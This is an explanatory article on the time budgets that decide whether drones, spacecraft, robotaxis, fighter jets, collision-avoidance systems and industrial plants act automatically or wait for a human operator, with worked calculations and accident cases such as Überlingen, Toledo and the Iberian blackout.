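Suppose a drone is crossing a lake 4 kilometres wide at 10 metres per second, with a suitable landing place on each shore. One kilometre out, it has enough charge for 440 seconds. Flying back takes 100 seconds, so it can hover for more than five minutes, waiting for its lost link to return, before going home. Three kilometres out, it has 240 seconds left. Flying back would take 300 seconds, so the drone would come down in the water. The far shore is 100 seconds away, so it can hover for at most 140 seconds before continuing. Landing immediately is wrong at both points, though it might be the best response over an empty field.

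The start of a return home can also be dangerous. By default, a drone running ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, climbs to at least 15 metres before flying back, which helps it clear trees and houses. If the drone is inspecting the underside of a bridge 12 metres above the ground, that climb would take it into the structure. It would be safer to hold position briefly and then leave the way it came.

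ArduPilot's settings allow for some of these differences. Operators can set a drone to continue an automatic mission after it loses the pilot's radio signal, or to finish a landing it has already begun. The second option avoids a pointless climb from just above the ground with a nearly empty battery. But operators have to choose the settings before take-off, and a setting that suits the flight over the lake may be wrong for the bridge.

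Other aircraft also need to know what the drone will do. In American controlled airspace, a large drone that has lost its link can alert air traffic controllers by transmitting the transponder code 7400. They can then keep other aircraft away from the route the operator planned for such a failure. If the drone switches to a slightly better route at the last moment, it may be harder to avoid.

### When a spacecraft can't afford safe mode

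Spacecraft have a standard form of pause called safe mode. After a serious fault, the spacecraft typically switches off instruments it doesn't need, turns its solar panels towards the Sun, points an antenna towards Earth and waits for instructions. This does little harm while the spacecraft is cruising between planets. It stays on almost the same path whether or not its computer is working normally, so engineers can take days to find the fault.

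Stopping can be dangerous during orbit insertion, when a spacecraft must fire its engine at the right moment to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. NASA's Juno fired its main engine for 35 minutes on 4 July 2016 to enter orbit around Jupiter. Its radio signals took 48 minutes to reach Earth, so the burn was over before the controllers knew it had begun. If Juno had stopped its engine early and waited for advice, it could have flown past Jupiter before any reply arrived.

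Engineers change how a spacecraft responds to faults during a critical phase. For Cassini's 96-minute burn at Saturn in 2004, they programmed the spacecraft to switch to a spare engine and continue if the first one failed. New Horizons wasn't going into orbit when it reached Pluto in 2015, but it needed similar protection because it would have missed its only close view of Pluto if it had spent a day waiting for help. It went into safe mode ten days before the flyby, and its controllers recovered it in time. For the flyby itself, they had prepared a different mode, in which the spacecraft would try to recover from a fault on its own and rejoin its schedule of observations.

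In December 2010, Japan's Akatsuki probe began a burn of about 12 minutes to enter orbit around Venus. After roughly two and a half minutes, the engine malfunctioned and the probe began to turn out of position. Its software shut down the engine and put the probe into safe mode, and the probe flew past the planet.

Continuing the engine burn might not have saved the mission. Japanese investigators traced the failure to a blocked valve in the fuel system, which had probably caused the engine nozzle to break. A damaged engine could have sent the probe off course or destroyed it. The shutdown made the probe miss its first chance to orbit Venus but left it working, and five years later controllers put it into orbit with its small steering thrusters.

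## Which deadlines leave a moving machine no time to wait or ask?

Juno's controllers were too far away to help with its engine burn. A robotaxi can contact its remote assistants in a fraction of a second, but it may pass its point of no return before any of them understands the question.

### Adding up the seconds

A car can consult a person only if four steps fit within its slack. The sensors have to register the hazard, the request and the answer have to cross the network, the person has to understand the scene and decide, and the brakes have to take hold:

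t(sensing) + t(communication) + t(person) + t(actuation) ≤ slack

For a car travelling at speed v towards something d metres ahead, with brakes that can slow it at a metres per second squared, the stopping distance is v² / 2a. The slack is the time the car takes to cover whatever distance is left over:

slack = (d − v² / 2a) / v

At 50 km/h, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps into the road 25 metres ahead, the car has 9 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.64 seconds. A round trip over Waymo's network within the US takes about 0.3 seconds. If sensing and braking each add 0.1 seconds, a remote assistant has 0.14 seconds to notice the request, understand the picture and decide, which is too little time for anyone.

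The table repeats the calculation for lower speeds. The last column shows how far away the car would have to detect the pedestrian to leave five seconds for a complete answer.

| Speed | Braking distance | Slack with a pedestrian 25 m ahead | Distance needed for a five-second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 16.1 m | 0.6 s | 86 m |
| 30 km/h | 5.8 m | 2.3 s | 47 m |
| 20 km/h | 2.6 m | 4.0 s | 30 m |
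| 10 km/h | 0.6 m | 8.8 s | 15 m |
| 5 km/h (walking speed) | 0.2 m | 17.9 s | 7 m |

At walking speed, the car has almost 18 seconds, enough for a remote assistant to look at the scene and reply. Slowing down gives the car more time because it covers the distance more slowly and needs less of it for braking.

A car that detects a possible hazard early can therefore gain time to ask by slowing down. Suppose it is travelling at 50 km/h when it detects someone standing in the road 60 metres ahead. If it holds its speed, it has 3.2 seconds before it must brake hard. If it brakes gently to 20 km/h and holds that speed, it has 7.2 seconds. It doesn't need approval to brake gently, since it can easily speed up again.

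If the car in the first example starts braking even a tenth of a second after the deadline, it hits the pedestrian at about 15 km/h. On a wet road where it can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 32 metres to stop, so it cannot stop in time even if it brakes as soon as the pedestrian appears. It should still brake at once, because that reduces the impact speed from 50 km/h to 24 km/h.

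### How software finds the last safe moment

Roboticists use the term "inevitable collision state" for a situation where no available manoeuvre can prevent a crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. A car that can only brake is in this state when its speed exceeds √(2ad), where a is its maximum deceleration and d is the distance to the obstacle. With 25 metres left and the brakes from the first example, that limit is 62 km/h.

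According to *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022), some researchers consider this test more robust than the traditional time to collision. Without braking, a car 25 metres from an obstacle at 50 km/h and one 50 metres away at 100 km/h would both hit it in 1.8 seconds. The slower car can still stop in time, but the faster one needs 64 metres to stop.

The time available to wait also depends on which manoeuvres the software can choose. At 50 km/h, a car that can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared needs 0.9 seconds to move 2 metres to the side. If the next lane is free, the slack in the pedestrian example rises from 0.64 to about 0.9 seconds. Software that can only brake will act a quarter of a second earlier than it has to, which is probably wise unless the next lane is certain to be free.

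Such a simple formula seldom exists for more vehicles and more possible movements. Engineers then use reachability analysis, which calculates either all the states a system can reach or all the states from which it can reach a particular state. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) describes the second kind, which works backward. The software starts from the states in which two vehicles collide and finds every state that could lead there within a chosen time if the other vehicle moves in the worst possible way.

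That worst-case assumption gives a strong guarantee but makes ordinary driving look dangerous. Two cars 40 metres apart on a two-way street, each travelling towards the other at 50 km/h, will meet in 1.4 seconds. The oncoming driver could swerve 2 metres into the wrong lane in 0.9 seconds, so a worst-case analysis may find the situation unsafe. But drivers pass each other like this all day, and they aren't usually trying to cause a crash.

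*Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (2020) uses predictions of what the other driver will do to narrow the range of possible moves the car considers. This lets the car drive more normally, but the guarantee then covers only people who behave within the predicted range, so it may not cover a driver who falls asleep.

*Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) sets how hard each of three cars brakes and allows a range of starting distances and reaction times. Its software can show that the cars always stay at least 2 metres apart or, if they don't, estimate the worst possible impact speed, which was 9 metres per second in one example. The results don't apply if any car brakes differently.

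A simpler rule, in *Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles* (2020), compares the car's braking distance with the free space ahead. The car stays safe as long as that space never shrinks faster than the car can brake. The rule works behind a lorry that slows down normally, but not when a child runs out from between parked cars and instantly cuts the free space from 80 metres to 8. No calculation of this kind can protect a child the software has neither detected nor allowed for.

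### Backup controllers

A car's planner may be a neural network that engineers can't verify for every situation. Hobbs and colleagues describe a way to use it anyway, known as runtime assurance. In the version called the Simplex architecture, a simple monitor watches the car and can switch control from the planner to a backup controller that engineers have verified. If the backup manoeuvre is to brake in the lane, the monitor repeats these steps many times a second:

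1. Read the car's position and speed and the positions of nearby obstacles.
2. Simulate what would happen if the backup controller took over now.
3. If the simulated car stops clear of everything by more than a set margin, let the planner continue.
4. Otherwise, switch to the backup controller and keep it in charge until the danger has passed.

The margin has to cover the distance the car travels between checks, which is 1.4 metres at 50 km/h with ten checks a second. It also has to allow for errors in the sensors and the simulation. The simulation must end in a state that the machine can safely maintain. A car can stop, though not safely everywhere, and an aeroplane might fly in a circle.

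The simulation must also run far enough ahead. A car braking from 50 km/h needs 2.3 seconds to stop. If the monitor simulates only the first second, the car covers 11 metres and is still moving at 28 km/h when the simulation ends, so a pedestrian 14 metres ahead wrongly appears safe. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) tested such a monitor on small vehicles and eliminated the remaining collisions by simulating much further ahead. The paper assumed without proof that the backup controller was safe.

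The monitor doesn't depend on how the planner works, so engineers can replace the planner without verifying the monitor again. The monitor can even supervise a person. But a sudden switch to the backup may be rough on the machine and its passengers, and can interrupt a task that needed only a small correction.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a gentler method on a modified F-16 fighter jet. The software, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's commands with those of the backup manoeuvre. A number λ sets the mixture. It is 0 when the aircraft is well within its limits, so the pilot has full control, and rises towards 1 as the aircraft approaches the edge of the region from which the backup can still save it.

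In five flights covering 14 test scenarios, a human pilot tried to exceed limits on altitude, acceleration and where the aircraft could fly. The software kept the aircraft within the limits every time. This is good evidence that blending works on a fast, full-size aircraft. But the limits were fixed in advance, so the flights provide little evidence about whether blending can avoid other people, whose movements the software would also have to predict.

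### Why Auto GCAS waits until the last moment

The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind on F-16s since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, prevents pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground, for example after they lose consciousness or become disoriented. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. Just before recovery becomes impossible, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is clear.

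Earlier systems only warned the pilot. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) explains that this wasn't enough because an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, a disoriented one may respond wrongly, and unnecessary warnings had led pilots to turn the systems off. A study for the US defence department found that the rate of such crashes had not changed despite numerous added warning systems.

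The engineers therefore had to choose a moment late enough not to annoy pilots but early enough to save them. They had pilots fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when it began to feel uncomfortable. They concluded that an automatic recovery should start no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground. By then, a pilot aware of the danger would already have acted.

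The same 1.5 seconds also has to cover errors in the map, the sensors and the prediction of the aircraft's path, so intervening this late requires everything the system relies on to be accurate. If those errors could add up to two seconds, the designers would have to accept either some unnecessary recoveries or some crashes.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, an average of more than 400 metres every 1.5 seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. During the third call, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) began to pull up, and it recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had understood the danger and given the right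 order in time, but the student could not carry it out.

The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their priorities, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. Pilots can switch the system off, which leaves them without its protection, and one predicted that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make them do so. For lift doors, Hobbs and colleagues would tolerate many more false alarms, because failing to detect a person is dangerous and passengers can nearly always take the stairs.

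The record so far supports intervening late. The system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure during 103 test flights, according to U.S. Air Force figures. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, perhaps because it is older. Since the system acts only in the last moments, most of these aircraft would probably have crashed without it. The U.S. Navy plans to install it on two more types of jet, according to Aviation Week (2026).

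Systems for avoiding other aircraft have proved harder to put into service. AFRL successfully tested a combined system in 2017, but lacked a suitable encrypted data link for fighters to exchange their positions. An F-16 can use a stored map to avoid terrain, but it needs current information to avoid another jet.

Airliners generally approach the ground less steeply, so their pilots have more time. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes Don Bateman, an engineer who developed ground-proximity warnings, on a possible automatic recovery system for airliners. He wanted it to wait at least six to nine seconds after the alarms before pulling up. The F-16 over Arizona lost more than half its height in about that time.

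### How much time TCAS gives the pilot

The designers of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which helps airliners avoid collisions, left the response to the pilots but removed almost every other step that takes time. TCAS displays an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". According to a booklet on version 7.1 from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the timing depends mainly on the distance between two aircraft divided by their closing speed. The instruction appears 15 to 35 seconds before their closest approach, depending on altitude. The distance between two airliners closing at 900 knots shrinks by about 16 kilometres in 35 seconds.

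An alert, typically 10 to 15 seconds before the instruction, prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft and prepare to manoeuvre. Robotaxi designers could similarly show an assistant the scene as soon as a car might need help.

TCAS's designers assume that a pilot starts to respond within five seconds of the first instruction, and within 2.5 seconds if the instruction changes. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, between 5,000 and 10,000 feet. TCAS gives the first instruction 25 seconds before they would meet and aims for a vertical separation of 350 feet. If one pilot begins the standard climb after five seconds, the aircraft gains about 460 feet, but a ten-second delay reduces that to about 335 feet, which is less than the target.

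An instruction from TCAS, an aircraft's collision avoidance system, doesn't leave pilots time to consult an air traffic controller. According to FAA guidance reported by Flight Safety Foundation, a delayed response can significantly reduce or cancel the system's protection, including when pilots delay because they are reluctant to depart from a controller's clearance. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend, although their TCAS instruction was to climb. The other crew was descending as TCAS had instructed.

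TCAS does wait in some situations. If one aircraft is flying level and another is climbing towards it, TCAS can delay its instruction in case the climbing pilot is about to level off at a safe height. It can also hold back an instruction when its data on the other aircraft's altitude are old or unreliable, and it gives no instructions below about 1,000 feet. FAA safety studies found that TCAS causes some near-collisions but reduces the total to less than a tenth of what it would be without the system.

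### How ACAS X decides when to alert

Engineers developed TCAS's rules largely by hand over many years. For its successor, ACAS X, they specify what they want to avoid and let a computer work out the rules. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012), from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, presents this approach as a way to improve safety without disturbing normal flights. It works roughly as follows:

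1. Engineers estimate how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or level off. They also assign a very large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to alerts and changes of instruction.
2. A computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. For each combination of heights, climb rates and time remaining, it finds the action with the lowest expected penalty. Staying silent is one of the actions.
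3. The aircraft carries the results as a table.
4. During the flight, the software estimates the probability of each position the other aircraft might be in, weights the table's values accordingly and picks the best action. It repeats this about once a second.

Suppose a collision has a penalty of 10,000 and an alert has a penalty of 100, and there is a 10% chance that a descending aircraft won't level off in time. Alerting now would leave a 0.1% risk of collision if the aircraft keeps descending, so the expected penalty is 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 101. In five seconds, it will be clear whether the aircraft has levelled off. If it hasn't, alerting then would leave a 0.4% risk of collision. The expected penalty of waiting is therefore 0.1 × (100 + 40) = 14, so ACAS X should wait.

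Suppose that five seconds later it is still unclear whether the other aircraft will level off. Alerting now has an expected penalty of 104. Waiting another five seconds would leave so little time to manoeuvre that there would be a 20% risk of collision if the other aircraft keeps descending. The expected penalty of waiting is therefore 0.1 × (100 + 2,000) = 210. Although the other aircraft will probably level off, just as before, ACAS X should now alert because less time remains to manoeuvre.

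The software simplifies a partially observable decision problem, like the tiger puzzle, by choosing each action as if it will know the true positions a second later. That shortcut would be a serious flaw in a car that has to creep forward to see, but it matters less for an aircraft that receives new data about its neighbours every second whatever it does.

Pilots vary in how quickly they respond to an alert. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer point out that alerts optimised for a fixed response can be less safe when pilots deviate from it. They replaced the fixed response with a range of possible responses and their probabilities. If, for example, a pilot has a one-in-six chance of starting to respond in each second, the average delay is five seconds, but 16% of pilots still haven't started after ten. Software that allows for these late responses may need to alert earlier or choose a different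 manoeuvre. Designers of remote assistance could model their reviewers' answers in the same way.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo with no passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue of oncoming traffic and ran into the road between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone. It braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

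Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports Waymo's account that the car detected the girl immediately and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph at 6 metres per second squared takes about 0.8 seconds and 4 metres. If a remote assistant had taken five seconds to answer, the answer would have come about four seconds after the collision, and if the car had held its speed while waiting, it would have hit her at 17 mph.

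A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, got involved only after the crash. The assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived. These tasks suit a person because they allow more time and require judgement about an injured child. Waiting before moving the car also matters because somebody has to make sure that nobody is under it, as the Cruise crash in San Francisco showed.

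Braking without asking was clearly right, but the car might have had more time if it had been driving more slowly. NHTSA (2026) noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough in those surroundings, according to EVMagz (2026). The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't give a probable cause.

A rough estimate from Waymo's two speeds is that the car would have stopped short of the girl from any speed below about 16 mph (√(17² − 6²)), if it had started braking at the same point and just as hard. A 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the crash site. At 15 mph, the car would probably have stopped with less than a metre to spare. At 10 mph, it would have stopped in well under half the available distance.

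Waymo defended the car by comparing it with a model of an attentive human driver. That comparison can show whether the car braked well, but not whether 17 mph was a sensible speed beside a queue of parents dropping off their children. People have more than a second to make that decision. Engineers can set a lower speed for school streets months in advance, and staff who know a street is unusually crowded can lower it further before the cars arrive.

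## How do industrial controllers decide what waits for an operator?

The designers of a chemical plant usually know which substances and equipment it will contain, so they can work out in advance how quickly each fault would become dangerous. They use these times to decide which faults can wait for a control-room operator and which the plant must handle automatically.

### The layers of a plant

In the reactor described earlier, the batch gives off heat as it reacts. Routine control keeps the temperature on target by opening and closing a cooling valve, and nobody reviews these adjustments. If the temperature rises too far, an alarm calls an operator, who looks for the cause and tries to correct it. If the temperature keeps rising, a separate safety system shuts the process down, or "trips" it, in this case by injecting the inhibitor. A relief valve that opens under high pressure may provide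 a last defence.

According to an article in the *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) of PTQ, a refining magazine, each layer of protection should act only if the one before it has failed. The safety system must have its own sensors, computer and valves, because a broken thermometer shared with routine control could mislead both. IEC 61511 is the international standard for such systems in the process industries. Its first part, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), covers them from specification to maintenance.

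Separate layers of protection can still fail together. At the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, a level sensor failed, so no alarm told the operator that a petrol tank was nearly full. An independent switch should have cut off the flow, but it failed too, and the tank overflowed, causing an explosion. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, cite the accident as a reason to design both alarms and trips properly.

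Engineers disagree about whether an operator can be part of the safety system. The *Functional Safety Podcast*, from the safety consultancy Kenexis, describes a long committee dispute over whether an alarm that prompts someone to press a button counts as a safety function. Ed Marszal, the head of Kenexis, thinks it doesn't, because nothing happens automatically.

### Process safety time

IEC 61511 defines process safety time as the time between a failure in the process or its routine control and the hazardous event, if the safety function doesn't act. Suppose the reactor's cooling pump fails. The temperature starts rising by 1°C a minute, and this rate doubles every four minutes. The inhibitor takes three minutes to stop the reaction, including the sensor and valve response times.

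| Time after the pump fails | Temperature above target if nothing intervenes | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0°C | Routine control opens the cooling valve fully, without effect |
| 4 minutes | 6°C | An alarm calls the operator |
| 8 minutes | 17°C | The safety system injects the inhibitor |
| 13 minutes | 49°C | Last moment at which the injection would still work |
| 16 minutes | 87°C | The vessel bursts |

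The process safety time is 16 minutes. Detection takes the first four, the operator has the next four, and the equipment needs three. The remaining five are a safety margin.

Designers can easily overestimate these times. At the alarm, the temperature is rising by 2°C a minute and has 81°C to go. The vessel bursts 12 minutes later because the reaction keeps speeding up, whereas dividing 81 by 2 gives about 40 minutes. Akintoye and Harrow start with this kind of division, then check the result with a computer simulation of the plant.

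The definition also causes confusion. Akintoye and Harrow count from the alarm, which gives 12 minutes for this reactor. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, counts from the trip, which gives eight. An engineer given only the number 16 could wrongly assume the equipment has 16 minutes to work. Kenexis reports that people revising the standard have proposed a separate term, "maximum equipment response time".

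A common rule of thumb is that the safety function should take less than half the time between the trip and the hazard. The reactor's inhibitor passes because it takes three of the eight minutes. Dearden says the margin is useful because valves and sensors slow down as deposits build up or seals wear. A function that starts at exactly half could slow down by 7% a year, compounded, and still be just fast enough after ten years. Dearden considers the rule somewhat arbitrary. For valves in clean service, he suggests assuming 2% a year, which would justify a smaller margin.

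Four minutes is far too little time for the operator's response to count as protection. According to Akintoye and Harrow, the alarm guide EEMUA 191, from an association of industrial plant owners, recommends at least 20 to 30 minutes for an alarm that serves as a safety layer. Tripping at ten minutes instead of eight would give the operator two more minutes. Sounding the alarm at 2°C above target instead of 6°C would add about two more, but ordinary fluctuations might then set it off. The operator should still try to restart the pump, because that could save the batch, but the plant's safety can't depend on it.

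Akintoye and Harrow reached the same conclusion for three faults at a plant designed to make para-xylene, a chemical used in polyester. In all three, the time between the alarm and the equipment's limit was well below the recommended minimum for an operator to respond. In one, a loss of refrigerant heats the gas leaving a compressor, where the alarm sounds at 80°C and the limit is 120°C.

On 19 December 2007, a reactor at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, overheated when its cooling failed during the company's 175th batch of a petrol additive. At 1:23 p.m., according to AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, the operator had a colleague phone the owners to ask them to return to the site. One of them joined the operator in the control room, and at 1:33 p.m. the reactor exploded, killing both men and two other workers. CSB (2009), the US board that investigates chemical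 accidents, found that a second, unintended reaction began above 390°F (199°C), slightly above the normal production temperature. The owners probably didn't know about this danger, so even a quick answer from them might not have helped.

### From a tenth of a second to half an hour

The time available varies enormously between industries.

| Situation | Time available | First response |
|---|---|---|
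| Short circuit on a high-voltage power line | About 0.1 seconds | Protective relay and circuit breaker |
| Person walking towards an unfenced robot, 1 metre away | 0.6 seconds | Sensor and brakes |
| Flame goes out in a gas-fired furnace | Under 10 seconds | Automatic fuel shut-off |
| Steam line overheats after a fault in its cooling spray | About 7 minutes | Routine control, then an automatic trip |
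| Fault in a nuclear power station | At least 30 minutes before safety may depend on operators | Automatic safety systems |

A protective relay detects a fault on a power line and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line. It has to act before the current damages equipment or the disturbance spreads, so there is no time to ask an operator.

The robot figure is based on a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, which machine safety standards generally assume, according to Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*. Suppose the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake. The person walks 0.8 metres in that time, and an arm moving towards them at 1 metre per second covers another 0.3 metres before it stops. The sensors must therefore detect the person more than 1.1 metres away.

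The furnace figure comes from an American Petroleum Institute guideline, quoted in CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). After the flame goes out, fuel keeps flowing into the hot furnace and can reach a dangerous level within those ten seconds.

### Why nuclear operators don't count for the first half-hour

British nuclear plants must be able to cope with the faults they are designed for without human help for about 30 minutes. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), from the UK nuclear regulator ONR, explains that this rule makes designers provide enough automatic protection to cover the period just after something has gone wrong, when people are most likely to make mistakes because they are under stress, face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. The 30 minutes don't come from measurements of how quickly operators respond.

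Suppose an emergency tank can cool a reactor for 50 minutes after the first alarm, and operators need ten minutes to connect another water supply. The safety analysis can't assume that they start before minute 30, so it has them finishing at minute 40, ten minutes before the tank runs out. A design with a 35-minute tank would fail the analysis, even if operators in a simulator always finished within 15 minutes of the alarm.

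Operators may still start a safety system early or repair a failed one during the half-hour, but they must not be able to switch off a system that is working correctly while the plant still needs it. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a misleading instrument reading convinced operators that there was too much water in the system. They cut back the emergency cooling water within five minutes, and about half of the reactor core melted.

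ONR compares its 30-minute rule with international ones. The Western European regulators' association, WENRA, also uses 30 minutes but counts from the start of the fault, whereas ONR counts from when the operator receives a warning. If the warning comes five minutes after a leak starts, the British period ends five minutes after WENRA's. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 for work elsewhere on the site.

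The American standard is ANSI/ANS-58.8. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, the 1984 edition set simple time requirements that helped designers decide whether operators or automatic systems should respond to a fault. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers calculating, validating and keeping track of the time for each manual action. The emphasis therefore seems to have moved towards checking what operators at a particular plant can do.

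In *Item B-17*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the benefit of replacing operators with automatic controls. It assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, and that automatic controls fail once in 10,000. If a plant needs a particular response in that early period once every ten years, operators would fail to provide it about once in 1,000 years, and automatic controls once in 100,000.

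Those failure rates were assumptions made in 1982, and the regulators described the uncertainties as very large. In 2000 the regulators closed the matter without new requirements, concluding that better training, plant-specific simulators and improved emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

ONR accepts that half an hour can be too cautious, for example for a crane driver who is already watching the load, gets a clear signal that something is wrong and only ever has to stop the crane. Control-room operators need time to diagnose the problem. *Plug Holes in Swiss Cheese Model* (2017) reports that operators much more often miss a problem or misidentify its cause than turn the wrong valve after diagnosing it correctly. A remote assistant would likewise need more time to work out why a car is stuck than to press "stop".

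### 3,712 alarms in twelve hours

An alarm helps only if the operator has time to deal with it. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, recommends that every alarm have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. ISA-18.2, a widely used standard for alarm systems, warns of "alarm floods", in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can respond, usually defined as more than ten in ten minutes.

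On 20 September 2022, operators at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, faced an alarm flood that lasted nearly 12 hours. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) counted 3,712 alarms at one control desk, which normally had a single operator. At the peak, 281 arrived in ten minutes, or about one every two seconds. The trouble began with a leak in the morning, spread from unit to unit, and in the evening reached the drum that supplied gas to the refinery's furnaces and boilers.

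- **5:41 p.m.:** An operator opens a valve to relieve an overfull vessel. This sends naphtha, a highly flammable liquid, into another unit, from which it overflows into the fuel gas drum.
- **6:10 p.m.:** An alarm reports a high level in the drum.
- **6:17 p.m.:** After a second, more serious alarm, the operator radios workers outside to check the drum. The desk has received 55 alarms since 6:10.
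- **6:46 p.m.:** Vapour from naphtha that workers have drained onto the ground catches fire, killing two of them, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey.
- **7:04 p.m.:** The valve is finally closed.

One operator told investigators that "almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in". The most frequent alarm warned of high flow into the fuel gas drum, which pointed to where the naphtha was coming from. It sounded 22 times in one minute, but CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

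Better alarm settings would have helped, but probably not enough. Six recurring alarms accounted for 47% of the 765 alarms that arrived between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m. A short delay before each could sound again would have prevented many of these. But even without those six, the operators would have received about 54 alarms every ten minutes, more than five times the flood threshold.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board criticised the refinery for relying on people to prevent the overflow. Engineers had considered an automatic control that would close the valve if the unit receiving the naphtha became too full, but a 2016 design review may have removed it. The reviewers had not considered that naphtha could reach the fuel gas drum. Naphtha did reach the drum in 2019, but operators closed the valve before any reached the furnaces. The refinery added no automatic protection afterwards. The operators'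 one success, under different conditions, may have made relying on them look safer than it was.

Measuring alarm floods by monthly averages also hid the danger. ISA-18.2 recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. CSB points out that this allows about seven hours of continuous flood a month, which could all fall on one operator. EEMUA 191 sets limits for shorter periods and describes more than 100 alarms in the ten minutes after an upset as "definitely excessive". The refinery's new owner has adopted that guidance and now analyses floods daily as well as monthly, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary*.

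The Toledo operators might have coped if they had shut down the troubled unit or stopped feeding it new crude oil, according to CSB. After a 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, British investigators similarly criticized attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, which HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the causes. Two operators there faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. An alarm flood is evidence that human review has stopped working, so a plant could treat a long one as a reason to move to a safer state.

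### Why not trip at every doubt?

Every unnecessary trip loses production, and restarting the plant is risky. The explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 happened while workers were restarting a unit. Restarts also bring more alarms. In July 2022, when the Toledo refinery was starting up after planned maintenance, the same control desk received an average of 31 alarms an hour, compared with five in January. The desk was in alarm flood 13% of the time, up from 0.2%.

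Suppose a shutdown loses $500,000 and the restart has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $100 million accident, which adds $10,000 to the average cost. If failing to trip in real danger would cause the same accident, the plant should trip whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 0.5%. Nearly all trips at that threshold would be unnecessary. If failing to trip would at worst ruin a $1 million pump, the threshold would be 51%, and it would make sense to look for more evidence first.

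A trip can also endanger other equipment. At Toledo in 2019, the trouble started when one boiler tripped and the whole refinery lost steam. A much larger cascade blacked out Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. As grid voltage rose, power plants disconnected, some to protect their own equipment, and this pushed the voltage even higher. According to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*, some rooftop solar systems were also disconnected by their own protection.

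The cascade took about 90 seconds, and restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation. Automatic systems cut off some customers to stabilise the grid. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that this could not stop the blackout because the voltage was too high. Cutting off customers helps when power is short, but it tends to raise the voltage further.

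No operator could have reviewed each disconnection in that time, and a device that waited for permission might have been damaged. People can coordinate the settings beforehand so that equipment doesn't disconnect earlier than it needs to. The European grid operators' final report, published in March 2026, called for stricter adherence to these settings, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*.

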